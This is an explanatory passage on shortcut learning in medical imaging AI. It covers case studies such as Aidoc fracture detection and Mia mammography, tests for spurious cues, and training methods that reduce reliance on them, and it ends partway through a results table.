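Radiologists who judged the software by its alerts would have noticed nothing wrong. Aidoc's positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) was 47.2%, which corresponds to a fracture prevalence of about 10%. At Wisconsin's prevalence of 6.4%, the company's sensitivity and specificity imply a value of about 36%. The hospital measured 38.7%, slightly better than implied, even though the software was missing 45% of the fractures.

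### How the definition of a fracture changes the result

Voter and colleagues reported that the software did worse on chronic (old) fractures. *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?* (Ridley, 2021) quotes their further finding that chronic fractures, fractures of bone spurs and fractures of the vertebral body (the main block of each spinal bone) each made up a larger share of missed fractures than of all fractures.

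The Washington study, *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm in Detecting Acute Cervical Spine Fractures* (Manasewitsch, Chorath and colleagues, 2024), counted only acute fractures. If the software flagged an old fracture, that was a false alarm, and if it missed one, that was a correct result. The Wisconsin study counted old fractures too, so it scored both cases the opposite way.

In an invented example, 60 of 1,900 scans show a new fracture, 60 show an old one and 1,780 show none. The software flags 51 of the new fractures, 15 of the old ones and 107 of the scans with no fracture.

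| | Any fracture counts | Only new fractures count |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scans | 120 | 60 |
| Positive scans flagged | 66 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 85% |
| False alarms | 107 | 122 |
| Specificity | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The same alerts on the same scans give a sensitivity of 55% or 85%, depending on the definition. The difference in definition could therefore explain most of the gap in sensitivity between the two hospitals, if old fractures were common enough in Wisconsin. It cannot explain why specificity was higher in Washington, because the narrower definition counts more alerts as false alarms. The hospitals also differed in their patients and the kinds of scan they included, and they may have used different versions of the software.

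The narrower definition is more relevant for triage, because a new neck fracture can paralyse a patient who moves, while an old one rarely needs attention within minutes. The FDA cleared the software to find dark lines in the bone "in patterns compatible with fractures", and a healed fracture may no longer have such a line. But Aidoc's summary does not state whether its positive cases included old fractures, so a hospital could not have known which of the two later results to expect.

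Both hospitals may have overestimated the software's sensitivity. They compared its output with a radiologist's reading and reviewed only the scans on which the two disagreed, so a fracture that both the software and the radiologist missed would not count as an error. Aidoc's website summarises a study of acute fractures in which the software found 96 of 108 (88.9%) and radiologists found 95.4%. This may not be separate confirmation, because the study has the same number of fractures as the Washington one and may include some of the same patients.

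The Wisconsin result shows a biased function, because the errors were concentrated in particular kinds of fracture. Many false alarms also came from degenerated spines. Voter and colleagues found no link between performance and the scanner model or the reason for the scan, so these are unlikely causes within that hospital. They did not alter a cue in any image, so the study does not show a shortcut. The study is also inconsistent about age, because patient characteristics made no difference according to the abstract, but sensitivity varied with age in the passage Ridley quotes.

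Aidoc has since updated the product. According to the summary that FDA released with a 2024 clearance, the new version had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 92.6% on 487 cases from six US sites. Three senior radiologists set the reference standard. The company reports results separately for thin and thick CT slices, with a sensitivity of at least 88% for each. Given the Wisconsin study, separate results for old and new fractures would be more useful to a buyer than results by slice thickness.

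### A breast-screening program and a machine update

Mia, a CE-marked product from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and advises whether to recall a woman for further tests. It was meant to be one of the two independent readers that many European screening programmes require. Sharma and Ng (2023), whose co-authors included Kheiron staff, concluded that it had the potential to fill this role across different screening programmes, countries and makes of equipment.

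Researchers in Aberdeen then ran Mia on three years of past mammograms from 55,916 women in north-east Scotland. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including those of the manufacturer used in Scotland, but had never evaluated it on this model of machine. The results did not affect any woman's care because the screening had already taken place.

| | Share of women recalled |
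|---|---|
| The screening service's own decisions | 5.0% |
| Mia, threshold supplied by Kheiron | 47.7% |
| Mia, one local threshold, before the machine update | 8.3% to 13.2%, by month |
| Mia, same threshold, after the machine update | 23.8% to 38.6%, by month |
| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the update | 13.0% |

At the supplied threshold, Mia would have recalled nearly half of the women. Its AUROC was still 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but its scores were too high overall for that threshold.

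Kheiron calculated a new threshold from a sample of the Scottish images. This lowered Mia's recall rate, but the researchers then noticed that the rate rose abruptly on different dates for different machines. Each rise matched the date that machine received new software from its manufacturer. Mia itself had not changed. The human first reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same, so a sudden increase in suspicious-looking breasts cannot explain the rises.

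Four machines changed at different times, which is strong evidence that the update was responsible, because a change in the women attending or in the season would not have followed each machine's update date. The update altered how the machines processed images, but too slightly to disrupt the human readers.

A modest shift in scores can cause such a jump, because almost all women in a screening programme are healthy. If healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and 11% of them lie above the threshold, raising every score by about 0.7 standard deviations puts 31% above it. Separate thresholds for the old and new machine software brought Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%, and with them it would have flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first human reader flagged 86.1% of those cancers while recalling only 5.4% of women.

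The cause was a distribution shift in the equipment. Mia's scores responded to something unrelated to cancer, but this would be a shortcut only if the machine's image processing had also correlated with cancer in the training data. The Scottish study did not examine whether it had. A network can also give higher scores just because an image differs from its training data.

New thresholds were a reasonable repair for Mia because it still ranked patients well, but they could not have helped Moleanalyzer-Pro much in Queensland. Its AUROC there was about 0.6, so any threshold would miss many melanomas or flag many harmless lesions.

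### Recalls

Independent studies like these cover only a few products, while the FDA's recall records cover every device on the American market. In those records, researchers linked 60 AI devices to 182 recall events, 43% of which happened within a year of authorisation.

The recall figures are a reason to examine new devices closely, but they do not show that the devices had learned the wrong rule. A recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it from the market. The fault may lie in ordinary software or, since some AI-enabled devices are whole scanners, in a physical part unrelated to the AI. Even a recall for wrong measurements could result from a programming error that affects every patient equally.

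The 43% is also hard to interpret because recent devices have had little time to be recalled later. Suppose FDA had authorised devices at a steady rate over four years and a device was equally likely to be recalled at any age. About 44% of the recalls so far would then have come within a year of authorisation. The real list goes back much further than four years but contains many recent devices, so this effect could account for much of the 43%.

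A device with no recalls may still rely on a shortcut. When a radiologist finds a fracture that the software missed, the patient gets the right treatment and nobody has an obvious reason to file a report. Even if someone does, a single miss looks like an ordinary error. Voter and colleagues found the pattern in Wisconsin only because they collected 122 fractures and compared the ones the software had missed with the ones it had flagged.

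### Injury reports and the TruDi system

Reports of harm to patients are more alarming than recalls but just as hard to interpret. In 2026, Reuters reported on injuries in operations that used TruDi, an AI-equipped navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. Nobody has proved that the system caused the injuries, and its maker denies that it did.

The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and major arteries, and surgeons sometimes damage these even when they use no navigation system. An injury report establishes at most that the system was in use when the harm occurred. Reports can also increase because more hospitals buy the system or publicity encourages people to report. To estimate whether the AI raised the risk, investigators would need the number of operations with and without it, and a way to account for differences in their difficulty.

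To explain an individual injury, investigators would need to know where the instrument was and where the screen showed it. If the two positions differed, the AI might be at fault, but the system might also have matched the patient's head to the scan incorrectly, or a sensor might have moved. Even if the AI was at fault, an injury report does not contain the comparison needed to demonstrate a shortcut, like the one Winkler and colleagues made by photographing the same skin lesions before and after marking them with a pen.

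## Tests that reveal a shortcut before use

Winkler and colleagues demonstrated the ink shortcut with only 130 skin lesions, a pen and a copy of the finished software. The manufacturer could have run the same test before selling the product. Researchers have developed many such tests, which differ mainly in what the tester changes: the image, the question, the training data or the model.

Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) The review covered 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. Those 37 deal with detecting or reducing shortcuts, so they cannot be used to estimate how many ordinary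 studies skip such tests.

### Removing the diseased region

One simple test is to black out the organ where the disease would appear and run the model again. If the model depends on the organ, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. A higher figure means something else in the image predicts the label.

In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) tried this with a pancreatic cancer detector. They took 82 CT scans of normal pancreases from one public collection and 82 scans with tumours from another, and the two collections came from different makes of scanner. They made four versions of every scan and trained a separate model on each version. For the noise version, they subtracted neighbouring slices from each other and averaged small, uniform patches of the result, which left no visible anatomy.

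| Version used for training and testing | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 | 0.89 to 1.0 |
| Pancreas removed | 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.0 |
| Noise only | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.0 |

The only model that had to use the pancreas performed worst. The held-out test had just 17 scans, so the order of the other three is uncertain, but all scored far above 0.5.

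Training a separate model on noise shows that the data contain a cue, but not that the whole-scan model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the whole-scan model on scans with the pancreas removed. It performed about as well as before, so it did not depend on the pancreas.

The test cannot identify which cue the model used, which in this case could have been the scanner, its settings or the way the contrast dye had spread. A high score without the organ also does not always mean the model used a shortcut, because a tumour often distorts the anatomy around it. Even the blacked-out area can reveal the tumour if its outline follows the tumour's shape. The noise images avoid both problems.

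In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the outline of the lungs by covering them with a plain rectangle. They trained models to detect five findings on chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection. With the lungs covered in both training and testing, the lowest AUROC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only each patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts do not account for the result.

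Models trained on complete X-rays also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, for all five findings. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference. Fluid collects around the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them, so a mask that follows the lungs closely can remove real signs of disease. Performance on the lung images rose sharply when the researchers included the whole rectangle around the lungs.

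### Targets that the image cannot show

Training a model to predict something the image should not contain is another way to look for hidden cues. Researchers at Dartmouth Health did this with more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer.

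Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, which are not the percentages of patients classified correctly. An AUROC of 0.63 is quite weak. A single yes-or-no cue could produce it if the cue appeared in 63% of one group's images and 37% of the other's.

The researchers attributed the models' ability to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays to differences in equipment and clinical site, among other things. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that attempts to remove these cues had little success because the models used others instead. The network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the association with diet would be real, though useless for medicine, if a knee X-ray reflects a patient's sex, age or weight and these are related to diet.

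Success at this task, like that of the networks trained to identify the hospital, does not show that a diagnostic model would use the same cues. The researchers say their result "merely establishes potential".

### Medical questions answered without the image

Developers often test multimodal models, which accept both text and images, on multiple-choice questions about scans. A tester can withhold the scans and ask the same questions. If accuracy stays well above chance, the wording of the questions or answers must contain clues to the correct choice, or the model may have seen the questions in training.

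*MedQA-MM* (2026) reports a test of 13 configurations of openly available models on six sets of questions. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The researchers also rewrote questions to remove particular cues without changing the medical content or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when they removed length differences between the options.

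The pattern also appears in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). The best multimodal model was right 68.8% of the time, and a model that could not accept images was right 55.3% of the time. An uneven mix of correct answers may partly explain this. One text-only model answered yes to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present, which would score well if most of the findings were present.

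*NeuroQA* (2026) cites earlier work by Asadi and colleagues in which leading models kept 70% to 99% of their accuracy without images. That range exaggerates the problem because random guessing also preserves some accuracy. A model that scores 60% with images on four-option questions would keep 42% of that score by guessing. Comparing image-free accuracy with chance is more informative. On two public question sets where guessing gives 25%, *NeuroQA* found image-free accuracy of 49.2% and 52.0%.

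Removing verbal cues is possible but difficult. For *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians selected 175 questions that they agreed required the image, but most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing without it. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) used new questions about CT and MRI scans, and text-only accuracy fell to the 25% expected by chance.

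A very low score without the image also needs checking. *MedQA-MM* includes a repaired set of 1,000 questions on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%, much lower than guessing would normally give. Refusals could explain this, or the set may favour questions that these models get wrong without the image. A low text-only score also doesn't make a set of questions a good measure of medical skill. On *NeuroQA*'s own questions about brain scans, text-only accuracy differed from chance by only 5.1 points, but clinicians who tried 100 of them averaged 48.9%, compared with 39.5% for guessing.

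These results reveal more about the questions than about how a model behaves when it has the image. A model that can guess the answer from the text might still use the scan when it has one. To test that, the chest X-ray study replaced each image with one for which the correct answer was the opposite. A model that reads the image should change its answer, while a model that relies on the text will repeat it.

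Training can raise a model's score on image questions without improving its use of the images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a finding that, on such questions, models given extra training on text alone matched or outperformed models trained on images and text. A developer who tracked only accuracy could mistake the higher score for progress in reading scans.

### Editing one finding at a time

A controlled edit is more precise than removing a whole organ because it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the image alone. The ink experiment and DeGrave and colleagues' swap of side markers both used such edits. Some cues, such as a second disease, can't be drawn by hand, but image-generating models can now add them.

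Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built an editor that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray. They took X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, made six copies of each, and added one finding to each copy. Then they ran four existing models on each original and its six copies. If the edit adds only a lung mass, the score for a lung mass should rise and the score for a hernia should stay about the same.

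All four models raised their scores for findings that the researchers had not asked the editor to add. In one foundation model, ELIXR-B, unrelated edits raised the scores for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs (oedema) by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another, Ark+, was less affected overall but gave higher scores for every other finding when the editor added a lung mass. Cooke and colleagues think that the models treat any visible disease as a sign that the patient is generally sick.

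The test depends on the quality of the edits. Two radiology readers judged 800 edited images and found 93% realistic, but the study included no real images for comparison. For the six findings the researchers kept, the editor added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. It also enlarged the heart, which was not requested, in 92% of edits for oedema and 35% to 50% of edits for the other findings. If a model raises its score for an enlarged heart on an image where the editor made this change, the model is correct.

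These unwanted changes cannot easily explain why adding oedema raised the score for a hernia. But when findings often occur together, a rise may be reasonable even if the edit is perfect. Oedema, for example, often comes from heart disease. The editor could also leave traces that a network can detect but people cannot see. Cooke and colleagues' results are good evidence that the models confuse one finding with another, but the effect sizes are uncertain. Results are less uncertain when a person can make the edit by hand, such as by drawing on skin.

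### Errors by subgroup and by training run

If the records include the suspected cue, a tester can divide the patients by disease and cue and measure accuracy in each of the four groups without editing anything. A model that relies on the cue will do badly on patients who have only the disease or only the cue.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, planted a shortcut to see what this looks like. They trained a model to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays from CheXpert, chosen so that nearly all the women had an effusion and nearly all the men did not:

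| Training images | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 4,975 | 25 |
| No effusion | 25 | 4,975 |

A ResNet50 was tested on patients among whom sex did not predict the disease, divided into four groups by sex and disease status. A model that used only sex would be right for everyone in two of the groups and wrong for everyone in the other two. The ResNet50's accuracy was 25.9% in its worst group and averaged about 79% in the other three. Its overall accuracy, with the four groups weighted equally, was 65.6%, which hides most of the failure in the worst group.

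Outside such an experiment, the same result would show that the function is biased, but not why. The comparison also needs enough patients with the unusual combinations.

Developers can test for underspecification by retraining a model with different random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their retinal experiment. The results should vary no more on the stress test than on the ordinary test. A handful of runs measures that variation only roughly. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation stretches from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, assuming the results follow a bell curve. The test can also miss a shortcut that every run learns, because the results may then hardly vary.

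### Why a heat map over the right organ is weak evidence

Developers often use heat maps to support a claim that their model is sound. A heat map shows which area of an image most influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area was responsible. If the brightest area lies over the lung, developers may conclude that the model has found the lung disease, when it may have detected a chest drain, which passes through the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats.

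Sourget and colleagues tested models trained to detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for the disease at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc's size with that of the hollow in its centre; disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The models had an AUROC of 0.78 on images showing only the disc and 0.58 on images showing everything else, as expected of sound models.

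The researchers then made the visible area slightly larger in one diagnostic group but not in the other. The AUROC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0, so size strongly affected its scores. A heat map centred on the disc would look right even though the model was responding to an irrelevant property. The organ-removal test had missed the problem for the same reason.

Many cues, such as image noise or a difference in exposure, affect the whole image, so they would not produce a suspicious bright spot on a heat map. Heat maps can also change when developers retrain the same model with another random seed. People usually inspect only a few heat maps and can easily pick examples that look convincing.

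A heat map is more useful when it highlights something that should not affect the diagnosis, such as the blue ink in the skin-lesion study, because researchers then have a specific cue to test.

### Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset

Achara and colleagues tried to turn heat maps into a statistical test called OSCAR. It compares three models: the one under test, one trained to recognise the patient's sex (or another suspected attribute), and one trained to detect the disease on data in which sex does not predict it. The tester divides every heat map into the same regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across all the test images to produce one ranking per model.

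If the model under test relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's ranking more closely than its interest in the disease would explain. The measure is a partial correlation. With T for the model under test, S for the sex model and B for the balanced disease model, it is:

r(T,S given B) = [r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(S,B)²)]

Suppose T and S have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a correlation of 0.5 with B. The partial correlation between T and S, controlling for B, is (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.73. If T and S had a correlation of only 0.25, their resemblance to B would explain all of it, and the partial correlation would be zero.

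For the planted shortcut in chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It was 0.89 in a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease. When the researchers added more women without effusions and more men with effusions to the training data, the correlation for chest X-rays fell towards zero, but the AUROC of a probe for sex fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. OSCAR therefore tracked the model's reliance on sex better than the probe, which measured encoding.

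OSCAR was less successful at showing where the shortcut was. The important regions were scattered across the chest X-rays, possibly because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to sex. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network but fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another, so the maps did not isolate the cause of the errors.

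OSCAR also has the weaknesses of the heat maps it uses. The images must be aligned so that a given region shows the same part of the body in every patient. A correlation between rankings is indirect evidence, since two models can use the same region for different reasons.

### Brown and colleagues' shortcut test

Age and sex are harder to test than ink because nobody can change a patient's age and take the X-ray again. Brown and colleagues change the model instead. They train many versions that encode age more or less strongly, then check whether the versions with more information about age also have more unequal errors. For pleural effusion, the test has five steps:

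1. Train the disease model in the usual way. Freeze it and train a simple probe to estimate age from its internal features. The probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average. A network trained directly on age was wrong by 6.4 years, and giving everyone the average age was wrong by 13.6, so the model had kept a little information about age.
2. Choose a measure of unfairness. The researchers estimated how the model's chance of flagging a patient changed per year of age, once for patients with the disease and once for those without. They averaged the sizes of the two slopes and called the result separation, s. Over ten years, the odds change by a factor of e^(10s). A separation of 0.02 therefore means a difference of about 22% per decade.
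3. Add a second output that predicts age from the same internal features, and train both outputs together. A setting, λ, controls how much the age task influences the shared part of the network.
4. Repeat the training with 25 values of λ and five random seeds for each, which gives 125 models. Measure each model's AUROC, separation and information about age. Discard any model with an AUROC below 0.8.
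5. Calculate the rank correlation between information about age and unfairness. A clear positive correlation counts as evidence of a shortcut.

In the third step, each training update changes the shared values θ as follows, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the direction that increases the error on a task:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age)

Setting λ to zero trains the network only to predict the disease. A positive λ also trains it to keep information about age, while a negative λ trains it to discard that information.

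In the results below, the signs are set so that a positive correlation always means that more information about the attribute went with more unequal errors.

| Disease and attribute | Average age gap between patients with and without the disease | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, skewed data | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
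| Effusion and age, balanced data | about zero | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | does not apply | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The first three rows are a good check on the method because the correlation grew when the researchers strengthened the link between age and effusion and disappeared when they removed it. Some versions of the enlarged-heart model with less information about race were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original's use of race seems to have had no benefit.

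The acne model's training data had the largest age gap, but the test did not link the model's poor results in older patients to an age shortcut. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or poorer labels. A shortcut remains possible, however. The correlations for acne (0.18) and for effusion in the original data (0.22) have p-values on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, but with about 100 models behind each figure, chance could easily account for the difference between the correlations.

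The test applies to a training procedure, not to one finished model, and it does not measure how much harm a shortcut does. It can mislead if the models trained at different settings vary little in how strongly they encode age, or if some age groups have too few patients. Random seeds can also change how strongly a model encodes age, so the tester has to check that λ really controls the encoding.

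### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

The main objection to this kind of testing is that someone must first think of the cue. No one would have drawn on skin without suspecting ink, and Brown and colleagues' test needs a recorded attribute. The objection does not apply equally to all the tests:

| Test | Must the tester name the cue? | Who can run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the organ or the image | No | Anyone who can run the model |
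| Train on an impossible target | No | Anyone with enough images |
| Edit the image | Yes | Anyone who can run the model |
| Compare subgroups | Yes | Anyone with patient records |
| Retrain with new seeds | No | The developer |
| OSCAR | Yes | Someone with the model's internals and similar images |
| Brown and colleagues' test | Yes | The developer |

A hospital that buys a product can run some useful tests without the manufacturer's help. For example, to remove the organ from the test images, it only needs to know where the disease should be. But tests that can be run without suspecting a particular cue usually don't identify the cue the model is using, so a developer learns that something is wrong but not what to fix.

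Software like that in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* can help with the search before training, but it can find only the kinds of problem its designers built it to measure.

Automatic subgroup discovery, or slice discovery, is applied to a finished model. A typical method groups cases that the network represents similarly and picks out groups with unusually many errors. A person then examines each group and tries to work out what its cases have in common. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework that combines several ways of detecting shortcuts, treats slice discovery as a line of research separate from probes and fairness tests. Achara and colleagues suggest combining slice discovery with OSCAR, because a model may rely on a shortcut in only some cases.

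Slice discovery does not require the tester to name the cue in advance, but a search through many groups will also find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being wrong for every patient, and a program examines 200 separate groups of 20. About nine groups will have an error rate of 25% or more. The tester therefore needs new patients to check whether a group's high error rate is real.

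The method also depends on the model making errors. A model that recognised only the source of each image in DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset would make none on a held-out test, so the method would have no group of errors to find. Mahmood and colleagues' pancreas scans also came from a different source for each diagnosis, but the noise images exposed the problem because that test does not rely on errors.

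Even when a discovered group is real, someone has to recognise what its members share, as the radiologist did with chest drains in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. A radiologist might not recognise what a group of X-rays has in common if they differ from the others only in faint image noise.

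## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

A developer who finds a shortcut can change the training data, the loss function, the network's internal features or the finished model's scores. Most of these methods require a record of whether the suspected cue is present in each training image.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to collect images of sick and healthy patients in the same way, from the same hospitals, machines and years. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, cite evidence from DeGrave and colleagues that careful selection of images can improve results in new hospitals, even if it leaves fewer images. They also warn that a model may rely on another cue when one is removed, as the knee X-ray models at Dartmouth did.

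If developers can't collect new data, they can reweight the existing data. In the earlier example with two hospitals, 30% of patients at A and 2% at B had the disease, and a rule based only on the hospital had an AUROC of 0.76. The weights below give both hospitals the overall prevalence of 16%.

| | Patients | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, disease | 300 | 0.53 | 160 |
| A, no disease | 700 | 1.20 | 840 |
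| B, disease | 20 | 8.00 | 160 |
| B, no disease | 980 | 0.86 | 840 |

In the weighted data, the rule has a sensitivity of 160/320 and a specificity of 840/1,680, both 0.5. It ranks a random pair of patients, one with the condition and one without, correctly with probability 0.25 and ties with probability 0.5. Its AUROC is therefore 0.25 + 0.5/2 = 0.5, the same as chance, so recognising the hospital no longer helps a model during training.

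Reweighting makes the data less informative, because each of the 20 sick patients at B now counts eight times. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), the effective sample size for the 320 sick patients is about 75. Oversampling, which shows the network extra copies of rare images, has the same drawback, and the network may memorise the copies.

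There is a second cost if prevalence really does differ in use. In the earlier example, a real sign of disease appeared in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A model that used both the sign and the hospital had a pooled AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the sign alone. After reweighting, training should produce the model that uses the sign alone, with these probabilities:

| | Reweighted model | True chance at A | True chance at B |
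|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 43% | 63% | 8% |
| Sign absent | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Within either hospital, both models rank patients equally well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Software that only sorts one hospital's queue would therefore work equally well with either model. But a doctor who acted on the 43% would badly overestimate the risk at B and underestimate it at A.

### Protecting the worst-served group

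Instead of the average loss over all patients, group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst. If R_g(f) is the average loss of model f in group g, and n_g of the n patients belong to that group, the two objectives are:

ordinary: minimise Σ_g (n_g/n) R_g(f)

group-robust: minimise max_g R_g(f)

The groups are usually combinations of disease and cue. The next table compares two rules for the same two hospitals. Each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

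| | Patients | Errors if the rule flags everyone with the sign | Errors if it flags only patients at A with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, disease | 300 | 20% | 20% |
| A, no disease | 700 | 20% | 20% |
| B, disease | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| B, no disease | 980 | 20% | 0% |
| Average | | 20% | 11% |
| Worst group | | 20% | 100% |

Ordinary training selects the rule with an average error of 11%, even though that rule misses every sick patient at B. Group-robust training instead selects the rule that uses only the sign.

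The best-known version, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), has had mixed results in medical imaging. Yang and colleagues found that when ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some models trained with Group DRO closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Group DRO did not reduce reliance on a shortcut in experiments by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), reported in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They added a small square to chest X-rays so that it matched the pneumothorax label in 95% of training images. They compared the model's sensitivity when the square matched the training pattern and when it did not. The difference was 91 percentage points after ordinary training and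 98 after Group DRO. It was 95 points after Just Train Twice, which needs no record of the cue because it gives more weight to images that a first model gets wrong.

Boland and colleagues used recommended settings and did not tune these methods for their data, so better results may be possible. The training set was also small, with under 3,000 images. A large network can memorise the few images that contradict the cue. Every group then has a low training loss, which leaves Group DRO with no high-loss group to prioritise.

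### Removing the cue from the internal features

Adversarial training uses the same arrangement as Brown and colleagues' shortcut test when they trained a network to discard information about age. With λ now a positive number, the loss is:

L = L_disease − λ L_cue

Feature disentanglement keeps the cue but confines it to a separate part of the network. The encoder produces two lists of numbers, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue, and training adds a penalty D when the two lists are related:

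L = L_classification + λ D(z₁, z₂)

Müller and Berens compared three choices of D. Two of them, distance correlation and mutual information, are zero only if the two lists are statistically independent. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, measures whether the two lists have the same distribution. It is a questionable choice here because two identical lists would have a discrepancy of zero despite being completely dependent.

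The benchmark used three public datasets, each with one known cue:

- handwritten digits, with the thickness of the pen stroke as the cue for whether a digit was low or high
- chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the cue for pleural effusion
- retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the cue for drusen, which are deposits under the retina

In training, the cue matched the label in 95% of images. The researchers then tested each model on images where this relationship was reversed. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features meant for effusion, with 50% being chance.

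| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, effusion | AUROC, drusen | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
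| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with oversampling, which matched mutual information but trained faster, taking 3 minutes instead of 52 on the X-rays. The evidence that adding distance correlation improves on oversampling alone is weaker than they suggest in their summary. For effusion, the only task with a natural cue, the difference of 0.01 is well within the variation between training runs. The clear gain was on the retinal scans, where they had added the cue themselves.

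Oversampling also raised the AUROC for effusion on the ordinary test set from 0.79 to 0.88, so removing a shortcut does not always reduce accuracy. The classifier could still identify sex from the features 67% of the time, which is further evidence that a model can encode a cue without relying on it heavily.

A 95% match between cue and label is extreme, although early COVID-19 collections came close. The methods helped less when the researchers weakened the match. On the digits, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of images, while for effusion several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Each experiment involved a single cue that the researchers had identified and labelled.

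### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Boland and colleagues wanted a method that did not require labels for the cue throughout the training data. They trained a teacher network on a small set of images without the cue, then trained a student network on a larger set that contained it. The student learned partly by imitating the teacher's predictions, which is a form of knowledge distillation.

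The researchers attached small classifiers to several layers of both networks. The student's loss combined its ordinary error with the differences between its predictions and the teacher's:

L = L_classification + Σ_i D_KL(student's prediction at layer i, teacher's prediction at layer i)

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Boland and colleagues included the middle layers because shortcuts differed in which layers they affected. Faint noise across the whole image made a network overconfident from its earliest layers, while a small square did so only in later layers.

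The experiments tested the method on pneumothorax in CheXpert, malignant skin lesions in the ISIC 2017 collection, and artificial brain scans. The table gives results for pneumothorax when the planted cue matched the label in every image used to train the student model. The test images came from Boston and had no planted cue. Augmentation means altering training images, for example by covering part of an image or blending two together.

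| Planted cue | Trained without the cue | Ordinary training | Best augmentation method | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.737 | 0.461 | 0.534 | 0.733 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.737 | 0.548 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Square in a random place | 0.737 | 0.688 | 0.730 | 0.763 |

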